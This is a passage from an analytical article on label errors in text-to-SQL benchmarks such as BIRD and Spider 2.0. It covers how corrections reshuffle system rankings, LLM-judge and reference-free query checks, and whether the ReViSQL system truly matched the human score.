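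The audit could have missed many errors because nobody systematically reviewed the questions the agent didn't flag. When experts later reviewed BIRD training questions one by one, they found that a similar agent had caught only 24.5% of the errors. The audit could also have produced some false alarms, since the reviewers started from the agent's argument that something was wrong.

### Is an ambiguous question an error?

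The reference query for an ambiguous question may be correct under one reading. A model that chooses the other reading will be scored as a failure, even though its query is also valid. A count of plainly incorrect references should exclude these cases.

The published counts give a lower limit for that number. In Mini-Dev, 78 questions are ambiguous, so at least 185 of the 263 faulty questions have some other error. That is 37% of the whole set. For Spider 2.0-Snow, the same calculation gives at least 58 of 121 questions, or 48%.

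Other counts vary widely. NL2SQL-BUGs, the collection of labeled query errors, reports that under 7% of the reference queries in BIRD's development set are wrong. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) had several people judge a sample of benchmark questions, and about a quarter of the questions drew an objection from at least one person.

| Count | Questions | What counts as an error | Share |
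|---|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | BIRD development set | A wrong reference query | 6.9% |
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | BIRD Mini-Dev | A reference query that needed changing, with the question and hint left as written | 16.1% |
| Pei and colleagues | A sample of benchmark questions | At least one annotator objects | About 25% |
| Arcwise | BIRD Mini-Dev | An error found by the company's experts | 32.3% |
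| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev | Any of the four patterns | 52.8% |
| Zhu and Choi | 2,500 BIRD training questions | Any error in the question, hint or query | 61.1% |

For a model that receives the original question and hint, the most relevant Mini-Dev figure is probably 16.1%, the share of references that the researchers changed without changing the model's input. The 52.8% figure is a better guide to how much work the benchmark needs.

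### Sixteen systems on 100 corrected questions

To see how the errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the hint in 17. For six questions, they also added rows to the databases so that wrong queries would no longer return the correct result by accident. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected questions.

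Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections, and four scored lower. Ranks changed by five places on average.

| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% after the researchers revised the benchmark. Of its 38 recorded failures on the original questions, 26 became correct answers. In 12 of those 26 cases, the researchers had changed only the reference query, and CHESS's original query had been right in 11 of them, since it already matched the new reference. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out DISTINCT inside COUNT, so the original reference counted the same thing more than once.

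In the other 14 cases, the researchers had changed the question or hint as well as the query. CHESS may have succeeded because the corrected question was clearer, so its original query may have been wrong. The benchmark was therefore at fault in at least 11 of the 38 failures (29%) and perhaps as many as 26 (68%).

Some of the change in CHESS's score did not come from the corrections. CHESS gained 26 points and lost four on the corrected questions, a net gain of 22, but its overall score rose by only 19. It apparently lost about three points on the unchanged questions, probably because its answers vary between runs.

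SFT CodeS-15B, a smaller model with extra training for SQL, fell from 56% to 52%. It had passed two of the original questions by leaving out DISTINCT, as the annotators had, and it failed them once the references were corrected.

Jin and Zhu compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking on the original versions of the 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the benchmark fairly well. It had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected versions of the same questions.

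These figures are imprecise. With 16 systems, the 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.32 and roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.85. A score of 81 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of 72% to 87%, so CHESS and GenaSQL may not be the best of the 16. The experiment gives good evidence that the original ranking is unreliable, but it doesn't establish the correct ranking.

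The ranking also depends on how the questions are corrected. When the researchers changed only the queries, not the questions or hints, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected questions. Some systems may benefit more than others from clearer questions.

### Judging whether a query answers the question

Pei and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by relying less on the reference. When a model's result differs from the reference result, a judge model first assesses whether the query answers the question, without seeing the reference query. If the judge accepts the query, it is then compared with the reference query to check for a reason to overturn the decision. Queries that match the reference result also go through this comparison, to catch accidental matches.

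With o3 as the judge, the method matched the judgments of human experts on 92% of 585 queries, compared with 56% for execution accuracy. The test included only queries on which two experts agreed, so it probably contained fewer borderline cases than usual.

These are some of the scores on BIRD Mini-Dev:

| System | Execution accuracy | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.2% | 50.6% |
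| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 88.9% |
| Alpha-SQL (32 billion parameters) | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| CSC-SQL (32 billion), trained for SQL | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| CodeS (15 billion), trained for SQL | 50.8% | 49.0% |

GPT-5 failed on 44.3% of the questions by execution accuracy. The judge's score is 33.2 points higher, so the judge must have accepted about three quarters or more of those failures. A query can fail by returning columns in another order or formatting a value differently, so not all of these failures come from errors in the benchmark. Pei and colleagues broke down the disagreements between the judge and execution accuracy for some systems, and in those, wrong references accounted for about 45% and ambiguous questions for about 10%.

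The gap between the two scores grew as the general-purpose models improved. It was much smaller for models with extra training, most of which had learned from BIRD's own training questions. Pei and colleagues conclude that this training teaches models how BIRD's annotators write SQL. On WikiSQL, too, a system could gain points by learning to repeat the annotators' habits.

The study tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, but none of its successors. The judge, o3, comes from the same company and may be more lenient toward GPT-5's queries than a model from another company would be.

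### Checking a query without the reference

In ordinary use there is no reference query, so a check has to work from the question and the schema. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested two such checks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose the question about the cyclist table is "How many countries do the riders come from?" and the model writes this:

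```
SELECT COUNT(Country) FROM riders;
```

The query returns 6, but the right answer is 3, because the riders come from France, Italy and Belgium.

In one check, called round-trip critique, a model is given the query and the schema, but not the original question, and translates the query back into a question. It might write "How many riders have a country recorded?" Another call to the model compares this question with the original, scores their similarity from 1 to 5, and rejects the query if the score is below 4.

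The other check, synthetic execution, works like a software test. The model invents a tiny database and works out from the question what the answer should be. If the database has two French riders and one Italian, the answer should be 2. The query returns 3, so the check rejects the query.

Alrashed and colleagues applied both checks to queries for BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on public datasets. For comparison, they also asked the model whether each query was correct. At this stage, they treated every reference as right.

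| Check | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Translate back into a question | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Run on an invented database | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Reject if any of the three does | 63.6% | 32.6% |

Combining all three flagged 64% of the errors, but it also rejected almost a third of the queries counted as right. Many of those rejections were justified because the reference queries were wrong. For example, one KaggleDBQA question asks how many acres burned in North Carolina, but the reference query looks up New York.

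### How many failures were correct answers?

To estimate how many of the references were wrong, Alrashed and colleagues looked at the 1,067 that had failed on an invented database. They checked 90 by hand, 45 from each of two groups:

| Result on the invented database | References | Checked | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference failed and the system's query passed | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| Both queries failed | 709 | 45 | 20 |

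Of the 63 faulty cases, 19 were ambiguous questions, and nearly all the rest were wrong queries. Allowing for the size of each group, the researchers estimate that about 674 of the 1,067 were faulty, which would be about 18% of the 3,815 questions in the three benchmarks. For BIRD alone, the estimate is 349 of 1,534, or 23%. These are minimum figures, since nobody checked the references that passed.

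The paper says that over two-thirds of "generator failures" came from flawed labels. The hand check doesn't directly support this, because its figure of 63 out of 90 is a share of rejected reference queries, not of answers counted as failures. The check also sampled the two groups equally, although one is twice as large as the other.

Other figures in the paper allow a better estimate. The invented-database check accepted 59.5% of the queries that counted as failures. After the hand check, the researchers estimated that it accepts only 41.2% of queries that are really wrong. If the difference comes entirely from correct answers in the pool of failures, their share is:

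```
share = (0.595 - 0.412) / (1 - 0.412) = 0.31
```

About 31% of the recorded failures were correct answers, with a range of about 19% to 40% because of uncertainty in the researchers' estimate. The true share may be higher, because the calculation leaves out any correct answers that the check rejected.

The revised figures also make the check look more useful. When run on an invented database, it rejects about 59% of truly wrong queries and only about 4% of correct ones.

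### Declining to answer

A system can use these checks to decline to answer when a query looks doubtful. A wrong query usually returns a believable number, so the user might prefer a warning. The published rates imply these results for every 1,000 questions:

| | Answer everything | Decline if any of the three checks rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 730 | 492 |
| Wrong answers | 270 | 100 |
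| No answer | 0 | 408 |

The share of answers that are right rises from 73.0% to 83.1%, but the system answers only 59% of the questions. It declines 408 questions, including 238 that it would have answered correctly according to the benchmarks.

If declining to answer does no harm, it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With X as that ratio, the two systems are worth 730 − 270X and 492 − 100X, which are equal at X = 1.4. The ratio is likely to be higher than 1.4 for a financial report but not for casual browsing.

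Checking a query by translating it back and testing it on an invented database also takes four model calls and over 90 seconds in total.

### Training on corrected answers

Label errors do more damage when a model learns from them. Zhu and Choi examined 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set and found errors in 61.1%. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2% and the hint in 18.2%. One question concerns users with a tweet that received over 1,000 likes, but the reference query sets the threshold at 10.

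At least two experts reviewed each question, and some questions went through four rounds. The standard was strict enough that a query returning only one of two tied winners counted as wrong. If a corrected query returned the same result as the original, the question went back for another review, so the corrections to queries generally change the answer.

They then trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, by rewarding it for queries that returned the reference result. The scores below are for greedy decoding on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Every row except the last is calculated from the differences Zhu and Choi report.

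| Training | Arcwise-Plat-SQL (only queries corrected) | Arcwise-Plat-Full (everything corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Original BIRD answers | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| Corrected answers | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Corrected answers and adjusted rewards | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on the uncorrected answers made the model worse, even though that set was almost four times as large. One reason is that the model learned the annotators' mistakes. In a separate comparison, a model trained on uncorrected answers used DISTINCT properly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it.

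About a third of the queries that earned a full reward had matched the reference result only by accident, so the adjusted rewards are lower when a program can show that the model's query differs from the reference query. They also include a penalty if the model doesn't explain how its query used each hint. The row for the original answers includes these adjustments too, so the 17-point gap in the Arcwise-Plat-SQL column between that row and the last one comes from differences in the training questions and answers.

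### Have models passed the human score?

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the finished system, ReViSQL, scored 92.97% on Arcwise-Plat-SQL with self-consistency over 16 samples. The human score on BIRD is 92.96%. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s and cost about seven to eight times as much to run.

ReViSQL's score differs from the human score by 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the 0.2 points that one question out of 498 is worth. The 95% interval for ReViSQL's score runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, so ReViSQL matched the human score, but the result doesn't show that it is better than people.

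The human figure also comes from different questions and labels. BIRD's leaderboard attributes it to data engineers and database students, who were scored on the benchmark's hidden test set. ReViSQL was scored on the corrected version of Mini-Dev, and nobody has reported how people do on that. People matched 93% of the hidden test set's references, which suggests that either a smaller share of them are wrong than in Mini-Dev or the people tested made the same mistakes as the annotators.

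The same caution applies to comparisons between models, since published scores rest on different labels:

| Answers by | Questions and labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden test set, original labels | 92.96% |
| ReViSQL, 16 samples | Mini-Dev, corrected queries | 92.97% |
| ReViSQL, greedy decoding | Mini-Dev, corrected queries | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 | Mini-Dev, corrected queries | Mid-80s |
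| Best system on the leaderboard, August 2026 | BIRD leaderboard | 82% |
| Gemini-SQL2 | BIRD leaderboard | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BIRD leaderboard | About 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BIRD leaderboard | About 70.9% |

The figures for Gemini-SQL2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.6 scored more than ten points higher than GPT-5.5, but some of that gap probably comes from the corrected labels.

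ReViSQL may also have an advantage over the other models on this test. Four researchers at the University of Illinois carried out the January audit, finished the corrections to Mini-Dev, corrected the training questions and built ReViSQL. ReViSQL therefore learned from answers that follow the same rules as the test, for example on when to drop rows with missing values. The other models had to infer those rules from the question and the database.

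Some evidence suggests that the training taught more than these rules. When trained on the corrected answers instead of the originals, Qwen3-235B scored 12 and 14 points higher on two versions of Spider 2.0, which has reference queries written by other researchers. The scores were much lower than on BIRD, at 37% on 135 questions and 56% on the 547 Snow questions, the latter with 128 samples per question.

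Even with corrected labels, some recorded failures come from ambiguous questions. Two of the ReViSQL researchers reviewed its failures on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and attributed 24 to ambiguous questions and 10 to the model. For example, one question asks about "Fresno schools", and the reference query uses the county while the model's query uses the city. If the researchers judged their own system fairly, its real error rate is about 2%, and even a perfect model could lose several points by interpreting ambiguous questions differently from the reference queries.

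*Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a November 2026 survey, still describes ReViSQL as the first method to report human-level accuracy on BIRD. It suggests that checking data may now improve results more than building more elaborate systems. None of these studies tested the frontier models released since August 2026.
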